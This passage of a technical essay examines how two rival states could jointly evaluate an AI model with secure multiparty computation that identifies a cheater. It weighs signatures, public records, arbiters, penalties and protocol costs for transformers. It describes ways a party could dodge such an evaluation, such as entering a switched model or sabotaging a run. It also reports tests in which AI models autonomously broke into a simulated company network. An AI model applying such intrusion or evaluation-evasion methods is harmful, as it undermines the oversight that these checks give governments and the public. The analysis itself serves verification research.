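The states can prepare the two kinds of evidence described earlier: a signed record of their messages, and committed random tapes that they open after a failure. How much this proves depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | What the signed record proves | What opened randomness adds | What outsiders still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends a wrong message | A sent it | The message was wrong | Whether A meant to cheat |
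| A goes silent | Nothing about the missing message | Nothing | Whether A withheld it or B discarded it |
| B accuses A falsely | What A really sent | A's message was right | Whether B lied or its checking software failed |
| A enters a different model | A took part | A followed the protocol | Whether A entered the promised model |
| A's software has a fault | A sent a wrong message | The message was wrong | Whether it was sabotage |
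| A third state hacks A's machine | Someone signed a wrong message with A's key | The message was wrong | Who controlled the machine |

In the example, a signature stops A from denying that it sent 71, but outsiders also need to know whether 71 was wrong. If the failure happens during preprocessing, they can check this using A's opened tape and the signed messages B sent to A. If B signed two different messages for the same step, those messages alone prove that B cheated.

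Once A has entered its weights, it has to keep its tape secret to protect them. The states then need publicly checkable commitments to the individual shares, so A can prove its share was 70 without revealing anything else.

The same evidence protects A against a false accusation. If the record contains a signed 70 and the commitment matches it, B's complaint is unfounded.

### Silence and deadlines

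A missing message is harder to judge because there is no signature to check. Suppose A's message for round 500 is due, and B says it never arrived. A may have withheld it, or B may have discarded it to make A look guilty. In both cases, B's record ends at round 499 and A can show a signed message for round 500, since A could have signed one after B complained. Because the evidence is the same, nobody can reliably tell from it which state is at fault.

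Receipts don't help, because B can discard the message and refuse to sign a receipt, which looks the same as if A had sent nothing. A trusted time stamp would prove that A wrote its message by a certain time, but not that A sent it to B.

The states can solve the problem by requiring A to post its message on a public record by a deadline, or to hand it to a neutral relay that logs the time, instead of delivering it to B. Outsiders can then check whether the message was there in time. If it was, B can't claim that it never arrived; otherwise, A is responsible.

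The deadline has to be long enough for a state to repair a broken connection, but a saboteur can use all of it in every round. With a one-day deadline, a computation of 1,000 rounds could take almost three years. With a one-hour deadline, it could still take six weeks, and the deadline would be short enough that an ordinary power cut could get an honest state blamed.

To save time, the states could exchange messages directly and use the public record only after a complaint, as in the VOLE protocol by Baum and colleagues. A complaint doesn't show which side is obstructing the run, so after an agreed number of complaints the states would switch to posting every message on the public record.

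To keep an operator from blocking one side's messages, several neutral operators could each keep a copy of the record, and a message would count as posted if any of them received it in time. Other governments can read the record. Masked values such as ε and δ reveal nothing to them, but the final shares, 70 and 51, reveal the test result. If the result is confidential, the states have to encrypt those shares for each other and prove to outsiders that the encrypted shares are correct.

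### A switched model

State A can follow every instruction and still cheat by entering a harmless model in place of the one it promised to submit for testing. Replaying its work would clear A, because every message is correct for the model A entered. Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021) point out in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* that secure computation doesn't stop a model's owner from changing the model. In their experiment, changing one parameter of a fair model made it unfair but more accurate, so an owner may have a reason to make such a change.

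To prevent this, A can publish a commitment to its weights before the run, and the parties can check inside the computation that A entered the same weights. The simplest commitment is a hash, but computing a hash on secret data is slow. The standard hash function SHA-3 needs roughly 35 to 48 AND gates (multiplications of single bits) per input bit, depending on how the parties apply it, while a hash function designed for secure computation needs about 14.

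Agrawal and colleagues' check for a switched model uses less than one AND gate per bit for inputs of moderate size. A first commits to many simple hashes of its weights, one for each possible challenge from B. B then picks a challenge at random, and the computation outputs only the matching hash. If A has switched the model, about half of the possible challenges expose the switch. In their tests, this check ran up to 60 times as fast as one based on SHA-3.

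A company that depends on its reputation may not risk a one-in-two chance of exposure, but a state that wants to hide a dangerous model might. A version for arithmetic on larger numbers, which suits SPDZ better, can catch a switch with a probability much closer to 1 and needs about half a multiplication per input number. Model size is another problem, because committing to a million bits took up to 15 minutes, and a million bits hold only 62,500 weights at 16 bits each.

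The commitment also doesn't prove that A uses the committed model outside the test. Someone has to inspect the model and sign the commitment beforehand, as a regulator would in one of the paper's examples. B should also commit to its tests, since it could otherwise replace the agreed tests with harder ones.

### Faults and break-ins

A software fault in A's machine leaves the same evidence as sabotage by A. If rerunning A's installed program on A's tape produces the same wrong message, a programming error becomes more plausible, but A could have put the error there on purpose. The states can avoid arguing about motives by agreeing in advance that each is responsible for whatever its own machines send.

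That rule is harder to defend if a third state wants the agreement to collapse. That state could break into A's machine, send the false 71 and sign it with A's key. The public verdict that A was corrupted would be correct, but it would not prove that A's government intended to cheat.

Recent tests of AI models make such a break-in more plausible. In April 2026, a model completed the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI later tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all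 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Two states would presumably guard and isolate their machines far better than a company network. But a vendor's safeguards wouldn't restrict a government with its own models. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

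These results also make it easier for a guilty state to claim that somebody hacked it. The cryptographic evidence can't refute that claim, because it shows only which key signed the message. Investigators would have to examine the machine.

### Which protocols convince outsiders when there are two parties

Many protocols guarantee a correct public verdict only if at least one participant is honest. That condition holds if only one of the two states cheats, even though outsiders don't know which one. It fails if the states cheat together, which could happen if both want to assure the world that a dangerous model is safe.

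| Protocol | Verdict for outsiders if one state cheats | Verdict if both cheat together |
|---|---|---|
| Spini and Fehr | None if the cheater starts a dispute over private messages | None |
| Orsini and colleagues | None, because outsiders can't check the signatures | None |
| Cohen and colleagues | For the building blocks of preprocessing | No guarantee |
| Baum and colleagues (2020) | Yes | No guarantee |
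| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Rivinius and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Yes |
| Rivinius (2025) | Yes | No, because the states can forge tags together |
| Baum and Zok (2026) | Only whether the result is correct | Only whether the result is correct |

Spini and Fehr's protocol loses most of its advantage with two parties. It normally responds to a dispute by choosing a new king, but when only two states take part, a single dispute makes both of them suspects and the run stops. A cheating state can therefore end the run with one false claim about a private message and leave no public proof.

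The building blocks by Cohen and colleagues fit the two-state case better because silent observers can verify the outcome of the oblivious transfers. For a complete computation, however, these building blocks guarantee only that the participants will agree on a cheater.

The 2022 protocol by Rivinius and colleagues covers the most cases, but with only two parties it can't guarantee that a run finishes if one of them cheats. That guarantee would require one share to be enough to recover a secret, and each state could then read the other's data. If the states might cheat together, someone else also has to generate the protocol's public parameters.

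### An outside arbiter

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Honorific Security*, replace the public record with an arbiter who gets involved only after a complaint. They argue that a public record doubles the communication, because the parties have to send every message to the auditor as well. Their protocol is for exactly two parties, but it uses a garbled circuit instead of SPDZ. State A prepares the circuit and State B evaluates it:

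1. Before the run, the arbiter gives A an encryption key and signs a commitment to it, which A passes on to B.
2. A generates the circuit from a short random seed. It encrypts the seed with the arbiter's key, signs the encrypted seed together with a hash of the circuit, and sends everything to B.
3. If B suspects A, it sends this evidence to the arbiter, who decrypts the seed, builds the circuit again and compares the hashes.
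4. If the hashes differ, the arbiter publishes the evidence and the key. Anyone can then repeat the comparison.

Neither B nor the arbiter can frame A this way without forging A's signature. The method is also fast because the parties postpone the checking. For a circuit with about 4.2 million AND gates on a simulated slow network, it took 11.9 seconds, including arbitration. A protocol that protects against malicious parties during the run took 158.8 seconds, and one that assumes the parties follow the instructions took 11.4 seconds.

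However, this design carries considerable risks for two rival states. Dai and colleagues assume that at most one of A, B and the arbiter is corrupt. If B and the arbiter worked together, they could combine A's seed with the wire keys B received to read A's weights. The formal definition also lets a cheater learn the honest party's input and choose its result, as long as the arbiter can expose the cheater afterwards. A state that mainly wants to steal the other's secrets may be willing to be exposed.

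The arbiter also can't tell which state caused the failure if A sends nothing or sends a message without a valid signature, because B then stops with no evidence to submit. The states would still need a relay or a public record for this case.

### A neutral third computing party

A neutral State C could instead take part in the whole computation. If at most one of the three states cheats, the honest ones are in the majority and can use protocols that finish despite the cheater. With the threshold scheme by Rivinius and colleagues, for example, any two of the three parties could recover a secret, so neither A nor B could stop the run alone by going silent.

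But then B and C together could also read A's weights, and A and C together could read B's tests. With only two states computing, A's weights stay private as long as A's own machine is secure. Adding C makes their privacy depend on C's loyalty and security as well, which would make C an obvious target for spies.

The states could require all three shares to recover a secret. This would keep A's weights private even if B and C collude, but any of the three could again stop the run. Even so, adding C would make ordinary identifiable abort useful, because C and the honest state would agree on who cheated. Outsiders who trust C could then accept its word without checking the cryptographic evidence.

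The right remedy depends on what the states fear most. A public record protects their secrets best but can't make the run finish. A third computing party with the lower threshold can make it finish, but the states have to trust that party with their most sensitive data. If one state regards the model as a strategic asset, a public record seems safer, run by neutral operators who see only masked or encrypted messages.

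### Whether diplomacy would be enough

Two states may not need identifiable abort. Cohen and colleagues accept plain abort for small, closed groups that can investigate by other means, and two states are the smallest possible group. Each state knows whether the other cheated, unless its own machine failed or was hacked. Governments also have diplomats, inspectors and intelligence services. A failed SPDZ run keeps their inputs private, so they can try again. A simpler protocol has fewer places for software flaws. Each state's allies may believe that state's account whatever the cryptography shows.

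This argument works until a treaty attaches consequences to the result of a single run. If a failed run counts against A, B can sabotage the run to harm A. If a failed run has no consequences, A can sabotage it whenever the result looks bad. Any fixed rule for unexplained failures rewards sabotage by one of the two states, so a treaty body needs to know who caused the failure.

An investigation may not be able to determine what caused a failure. In 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had four cameras in a workshop at Karaj, Iran. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. That February, Iran stopped applying the extra inspection measures in the 2015 nuclear deal, but it let the cameras keep recording and stored the data in Iran under seal. Iran removed the cameras after an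 incident at the site on 23 June.

According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the agency asked in July and again in August to check the condition of the cameras. Inspectors did not see them until 4 September, when they found one destroyed and another badly damaged. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

Iran and the IAEA gave conflicting accounts. Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that Iran blamed Israel for an apparent sabotage attack and said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, rejected this. Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* quotes an unnamed Iranian official as saying that the attack had destroyed the storage device. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*,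 also in Arms Control Today, reports that Grossi doubted the device had simply vanished.

The IAEA couldn't settle the matter by itself because it needed Iran's permission to investigate. On 26 September, Iran refused to let inspectors into the workshop. The IAEA said this was contrary to a joint statement from two weeks earlier. In December, the IAEA announced a compromise: it would install new cameras, but Iran's security and judicial officials could examine a sample camera first.

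Diplomacy thus restored the monitoring but did not recover the missing evidence. Grossi said experts would use "analysis, projections, modelling" to fill the gap (Space War, *UN nuclear chief casts doubt on missing Iran data*). Six months later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reported that the agency still couldn't rule out that the workshop had produced parts before the new cameras were in place. It concluded that the agency could not recover a complete picture of Iran's production of those parts since February 2021.

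Like signatures, the seals at Karaj could show whether someone had tampered with the recordings that inspectors recovered, but not what had happened to the missing one. A copy stored outside Iran would have survived, just as a message on a public record survives if a state destroys its own files. The dispute also shows that an inspector can be accused, as an arbiter could be. The comparison is limited because two states can repeat a failed computation, but lost footage can't be recorded again.

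### When being named deters a state

Naming a cheater prevents sabotage only if the cheater expects to lose by it. As Cleve's theorem implies, no general two-party protocol can stop a state from quitting after it has seen the result. Suppose A sees that its model failed 20 tests and spoils the final check, so that B can't rely on the number. Call A's gain from this *G*, the penalty *P*, and the probability that outsiders correctly name A *q*. A has no reason to quit if

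*qP* > *G*.

If *G* is 10 and outsiders always name the cheater, any penalty above 10 is enough. If they name it only half the time, the penalty must exceed 20.

This is the reasoning behind covert security, which catches a cheater with a fixed probability. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a version that also produces a certificate proving the cheating to outsiders without revealing any honest party's private data. But Dai and colleagues note that nobody knows how to choose the right probability before a run. With two states, that probability would depend on *G*, which each state keeps secret.

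A cheater will also choose the method that is hardest to prove. If outsiders can identify who sent a false number 99% of the time but who caused a silence only 5% of the time, then *q* is 0.05 and the penalty must exceed 200. Better evidence about false numbers achieves little until the states also deal with silence.

Wrong verdicts weaken deterrence as well. If outsiders name an honest state with probability *f*, because of a software fault or a break-in, that state already expects to lose *fP*. Cheating then adds only (*q* − *f*)*P* to its expected penalty, so the condition becomes

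(*q* − *f*)*P* > *G*.

With *q* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, the penalty has to exceed about 14.3 instead of 11.1. Raising the penalty further would deter cheating more, but it would also make honest states more reluctant to take part.

A treaty can reduce the gain from spoiling a run instead of raising the penalty. If outsiders can prove that A spoiled the run, the treaty can treat A's model as having failed the tests, so A gains nothing by hiding a bad result. This doesn't work against B, because B might quit after learning A's result and would keep that knowledge. Rivinius and colleagues suggest financial or contractual penalties for servers that misbehave. Between states, the closest equivalent would be money deposited with a neutral party before the run, because no court could easily collect a fine from a government afterwards.

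## Running a model evaluation with cheater identification

Penalties for spoiling a run make sense only if the two states could complete an honest run. With SPDZ-style protection, they can do so for small neural networks, but not yet for the large language models a treaty would most likely cover. The extra work of identifying a cheater is only a small part of the reason.

### What the states would have to compute

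State A enters its weights, State B enters its test questions and the correct answers, and the protocol outputs only the score. Both states have to know which gates they are computing, so B also learns how many layers the model has and how wide they are. To hide that, A would have to pad the model with dummy layers, which adds computation.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix products, which multiply each list by a large table of weights. The model uses each weight in about one multiplication per token, so a model with a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications per token.

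The model applies non-linear steps between the matrix products. Softmax turns scores into proportions, GELU suppresses negative numbers, and LayerNorm rescales a list to a standard spread. *Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, explains that these steps need comparisons, table lookups, divisions and reciprocal square roots, which fit poorly with the additions and multiplications that secure computation does efficiently. In Privformer, an earlier three-party system with malicious security, comparisons alone took about half the running time on a local network and over 80% on a wide-area network.

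Some systems save time by replacing these steps with simpler functions. Cheng and colleagues report that this can reduce accuracy by more than 5% unless the owner retrains the model. This is a bigger problem for an evaluation, because the states would be testing a different model from the one A uses. Mosformer keeps the original functions and shrinks the lookup tables instead. A table for dividing 32-bit numbers would need over four billion entries, but rescaling the input to a narrow range reduces this to fewer than 4,096. Accuracy stays within 2% of the original, so a treaty with a pass mark would still need some margin.

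Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because the parties can compare each answer with B's answer key inside the computation and count the matches. Free-text answers need a grader. Either a second model grades them inside the computation, or B reads them and learns much more about A's model than its score.

### An estimate from 2016

MASCOT, the 2016 protocol that makes triples with oblivious transfer, needs 180*n*(*n* − 1) kilobits of traffic per triple. For two parties, that is 360 kilobits, or 45 kilobytes. Generating one token from a billion-parameter model takes roughly a billion multiplications, and therefore about 45 terabytes of traffic. Sending this over a 10-gigabit link takes at least five hours, even if the link runs at full speed in both directions. A test of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each would need 4.5 exabytes.

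Almost all of this is preprocessing. In the online phase, two parties send four field elements per multiplication. With a 128-bit prime, that is 64 bytes per multiplication, or 64 gigabytes per token.

The estimate is out of date for ordinary SPDZ, but not for every protocol that identifies cheaters. Cohen and colleagues build their protocol on MASCOT and calculate that it sends about 50% more data than MASCOT does, which would raise the traffic for one token to about 68 terabytes.

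### Masking a whole matrix at once

Using a separate triple for every multiplication is wasteful when the same weights return for every token. The parties can instead prepare a matrix triple: a random list *a*, a random matrix *B* and their product *C* = *aB*. To multiply the secret list *x* by the weight matrix *W*, they open *E* = *x* − *a* and *D* = *W* − *B*, and compute

*xW* = *C* + *aD* + *EB* + *ED*.

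This is the earlier multiplication formula with lists and matrices in place of single numbers. The parties can keep *B* for the next token if they choose a new *a*. Reusing *B* is safe because it hides the same secret both times, although reusing a mask is normally dangerous. If a weight is 7 and its mask is 90, the parties open 18 modulo 101, and nobody learns anything new if they open 18 again.

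A transformer with 24 layers and a hidden size of 2,048 has about 1.2 billion weights in its matrices, but only about 344,000 numbers enter those matrices for each token. With 128-bit numbers, two parties exchange 39 gigabytes once to open the masked weights, then about 11 megabytes per token for the products with these matrices. The non-linear steps and the products inside the attention mechanism, where both factors change with every token, require additional communication.

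The parties still have to produce a new *a* and *C* for every token. *Dishonest Majority Multiparty Computation over Matrix Rings* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) adapts SPDZ to whole matrices for this kind of workload. The traffic for such a triple can grow with the length of the lists instead of the number of weights, although the computation still involves every weight. For example, one party can send an encrypted list, and the other can multiply it by its share of the matrix.

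Another way to reduce the traffic is to expand short seeds into triples with a *pseudorandom correlation generator*, as is done for VOLE. In *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ*, Li and Song (2026) report that semi-honest SPDZ with such a generator sends 4*n* field elements per multiplication, while one group of earlier malicious protocols sends 10*n* or more. They aim to close that gap.

| Two parties, 128-bit field | Traffic for a billion multiplications |
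|---|---|
| MASCOT, preprocessing | 45 TB |
| MASCOT with identification by Cohen and colleagues | About 68 TB |
| Malicious SPDZ with generated triples, at 10*n* elements | 320 GB |
| VOLE protocol by Baum and colleagues, online and tagging | 128 GB |

The last row includes identification but leaves out signatures and the small amount of traffic for the seeds. By this count, a protocol that identifies the cheater could send several hundred times less data than MASCOT, which has no cheater identification. The parties still have to do computation, though. *Dishonest-Majority Secure Computation via PIR-Authenticated Multiplication Triples* (Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues, 2026) still describes generating triples with tags as the bottleneck of SPDZ-type protocols.

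### What neural-network systems achieve now

Published timings are hard to compare. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, find that evaluations often use narrow, fragmented setups and report one measure, such as the online time for a particular batch size. The strength of the attacker also varies:

| Model and input | Weights | Attacker | Online time | Online traffic | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
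| ResNet-18, one small picture | 11 million | Malicious, one of two parties | 25.8 s | 4.15 GB | 10 Gbit/s, 0.1 ms round trip |
| ResNet-18, one small picture | 11 million | Malicious, one of two parties | About 6 minutes | 4.15 GB | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms round trip |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | 110 million | Semi-honest, with a trusted dealer | 1.61 s | 1.06 GB | One graphics card per party |
| BERT-large, 128 tokens | 340 million | Semi-honest, with a trusted dealer | 4.03 s | 2.83 GB | One graphics card per party |

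ResNet-18 is an image classifier, and its figures date from 2024. BERT is a transformer that processes text but doesn't generate it. The BERT rows show results for Sigma, the baseline in *FuseFSS* (2026). FuseFSS reduces the time for BERT-base to 1.15 seconds.

Both systems use *function secret sharing*. Each party receives a compact key for a function, such as testing whether a number is negative, applies the key to a masked number that both can see, and gets a share of the answer. This replaces many rounds of messages with a stock of keys. For one pass through BERT-base, *FuseFSS* needs 13.7 gigabytes of keys, so 1,000 test questions would use 13.7 terabytes. In Sigma, a trusted third party makes the keys. State B could read A's weights if it colluded with that party.

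*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) extended function secret sharing to protect against malicious parties. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) runs BERT and GPT models with the same level of protection, 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as *SHARK* and with 66.7% less traffic for BERT-base. Cheng and colleagues called malicious two-party inference for transformers an open challenge as recently as October 2025, so this part of the field is moving quickly. Rival states would still have to find a dealer they both trust to make the keys, or run a slower protocol to make them jointly.

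Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *SMASH* that existing maliciously secure frameworks suffer a "performance collapse" on large models. In the best cases, their framework runs 18.9 times as fast as competitors including MP-SPDZ and sends 103 times less data. The comparison with MP-SPDZ doesn't by itself establish that the framework is secure against a dishonest majority, because MP-SPDZ contains protocols for both honest and dishonest majorities.

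Other teams assume a weaker adversary. Mosformer runs BERT and GPT-2 with malicious security on three servers, of which only one may be corrupt. It is faster online than two semi-honest three-party systems that need about 20 seconds per token for the smallest GPT-2. *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds a helper that is assumed to follow the protocol. Two states could use either design only with a neutral third state, and they would again face the problem of trusting it.

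The online times above exclude preprocessing, which can take hours where the online phase takes seconds, as in the image-recognition test by Veldhuizen and colleagues. Bazba (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning*, ran six protocols with preprocessing designed for machine learning and likewise found that the malicious ones need far more preprocessing than the semi-honest ones.

### Adding identification

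None of these fast systems appears to identify a cheater. Rivinius measured ratios of 4.21 and 2.35 for online multiplication. Applied to ResNet-18, the first would raise 25.8 seconds to a little under two minutes, and the second would raise six minutes to about 14. These estimates are rough at best, because Rivinius timed plain multiplications and ResNet-18 also needs many comparisons.

Even a factor of four wouldn't determine whether an evaluation is possible. The harder task is adding cheater identification to the specialized preprocessing. If a matrix triple or a comparison key is wrong, the parties need a way to find out who corrupted it, but the existing methods for identifying cheaters cover ordinary triples.

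### Two incompatible number systems

The fast systems and the identification protocols also use different arithmetic. Much machine-learning work computes modulo a power of two, such as 2⁶⁴, because processors do that automatically. De Viti and colleagues note that this makes additions fast and helps with comparisons and extracting individual bits. SPDZ and most related protocols that identify cheaters work modulo a large prime, and the 2020 protocol by Baum and colleagues works on single bits.

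SPDZ's tags are unsafe modulo a power of two. Suppose the parties compute modulo 16 and a cheater adds 8 to a secret. The check detects the error only if the key times 8 is nonzero modulo 16. That product is zero for every even key, so the cheater succeeds half the time. A larger modulus doesn't help, since adding 2⁶³ to a 64-bit number also goes undetected for every even key.

A variant called SPDZ2k solves this with extra bits. If the parties compute modulo 256 to protect numbers modulo 16, and choose a key from 0 to 15, a cheater who adds 8 goes unnoticed only when the key is 0. The ResNet-18 test used 64 extra bits for 64-bit numbers, which doubles the length of every share.

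The arguments behind identification would need similar repairs. The argument that VOLE tags can't be forged requires dividing by the difference between two numbers, but division by 8, for example, is impossible modulo 16. Spini and Fehr's block check relies on a polynomial having few zeros, but modulo 16 the polynomial 8*e* is zero for eight of the sixteen values of *e*. The success of SPDZ2k suggests that such repairs are possible, but they would require new proofs, and the extra bits would increase the traffic.

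The states could instead run the model modulo a prime. Models use fractions, which the parties store as scaled whole numbers. With a scale of 4,096, the weight 0.75 becomes 3,072. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the parties have to divide by 4,096 after every matrix product. An ordinary processor can do this by dropping 12 bits, but dividing secret-shared values takes a small separate protocol.

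Computing on single bits takes few gates for a comparison but many for a multiplication. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand AND gates, so generating one token from a billion-parameter model takes about a trillion. At the speed Dai and colleagues measured for their two-party circuit, 4.2 million gates in 11.9 seconds, that would take about a month.

Parties can also switch between number systems during a run. With malicious security, each switch uses up random bits that the parties hold in both forms, and a protocol with identifiable abort would have to trace errors in those bits too.

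### What could run today

Adding up scores is the easiest case. Suppose ten laboratories have tested the same model and want to publish the total number of failures without revealing their individual results. This requires only additions, for which Rivinius's protocol with public identification is about as fast as SPDZ. But somebody has to run the model unprotected first, so the protocol hides only the scores, not the model's weights.

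Small classifiers could also be evaluated this way, with no known obstacle, but the software hasn't been written yet. For example, State A might have a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and State B a secret list of requests that the filter should catch. If the filter took as long to run as ResNet-18, the online phase of 1,000 checks with cheater identification would take about 30 hours on a fast local network and ten days on the slow one, plus preprocessing.

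Evaluating a single layer takes even less time. With malicious security, multiplying a secret list of 2,048 numbers by a matrix of about two million weights takes 35 milliseconds on a fast network and 2.8 seconds on a slow one. B could use this to spot-check one step of a larger model, though it would learn little about how the whole model behaves.

Secure computation is too slow to generate long answers from large models. Even with semi-honest parties and a trusted dealer, one pass through a model with seven billion weights takes about 27 seconds on graphics cards. If every token took that long, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take five months. Many recent models save time by using only part of their weights for each token. They would lose much of this saving in a secure computation, because the choice of weights depends on B's secret question and must be hidden from the parties.

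Distance between the parties adds delays that faster processors can't remove. A comparison in Mosformer takes 18 rounds of communication. If each of a layer's four main non-linear steps needed just one comparison, a 24-layer model would need 1,728 rounds per token, or about 86 seconds at 50 milliseconds per round. Function secret sharing can reduce the number of rounds, but posting every message on a public record would make each round slower.

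Tests of dangerous abilities are often more complex than lists of questions. In the institute's simulated attack on a company network, the model worked for hours, choosing each step after seeing the result of the previous one. The simulated network would also have to run inside the secure computation, or its operator would see everything the model did.

### What evaluators use instead

Outside evaluators of large models mostly rely on supervised access. The developer keeps the model's weights on its own machines and lets the evaluators send the model questions, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way before its release in 2024. The developer may see the questions, and the evaluators have to trust that the right model is answering them.

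Secure hardware can hide both. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner and signs a statement about which program it is running. The nonprofit OpenMined has piloted this approach with Anthropic and the British institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. Enclaves run at close to normal speed, so they can handle far larger models than SPDZ can.

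No published proposal or pilot for third-party or cross-border evaluation appears to ask for cheater identification. De Viti and colleagues list identifiable abort as a remedy against parties that repeatedly force a computation to stop, but only as general advice about multiparty computation. Evaluators have had little reason to ask for it. Under supervised access, the developer controls the machines, so everyone knows whom to question when a test stops early. The evaluators and developers also cooperate voluntarily and can repeat the test.

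Rival states have more reason both to want cheater identification and to distrust an enclave. The chip's manufacturer may be based in one of the two states, and whoever houses the machine can attack the hardware or cut the power. If the machine shuts down, the enclave's signed statement doesn't show why.

Combining enclaves with multiparty computation looks more practical than running the whole model under SPDZ. The states could run the model in enclaves at a jointly guarded site and have the enclaves split the graded answers into shares. They would use a protocol with public identification only for adding up the score. Cheating in that last step would leave evidence, but the states would still depend on the hardware and the guards for everything before it. No form of identifiable abort would reveal that A had loaded a different model, so inspectors would have to check the weights before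 the test began.
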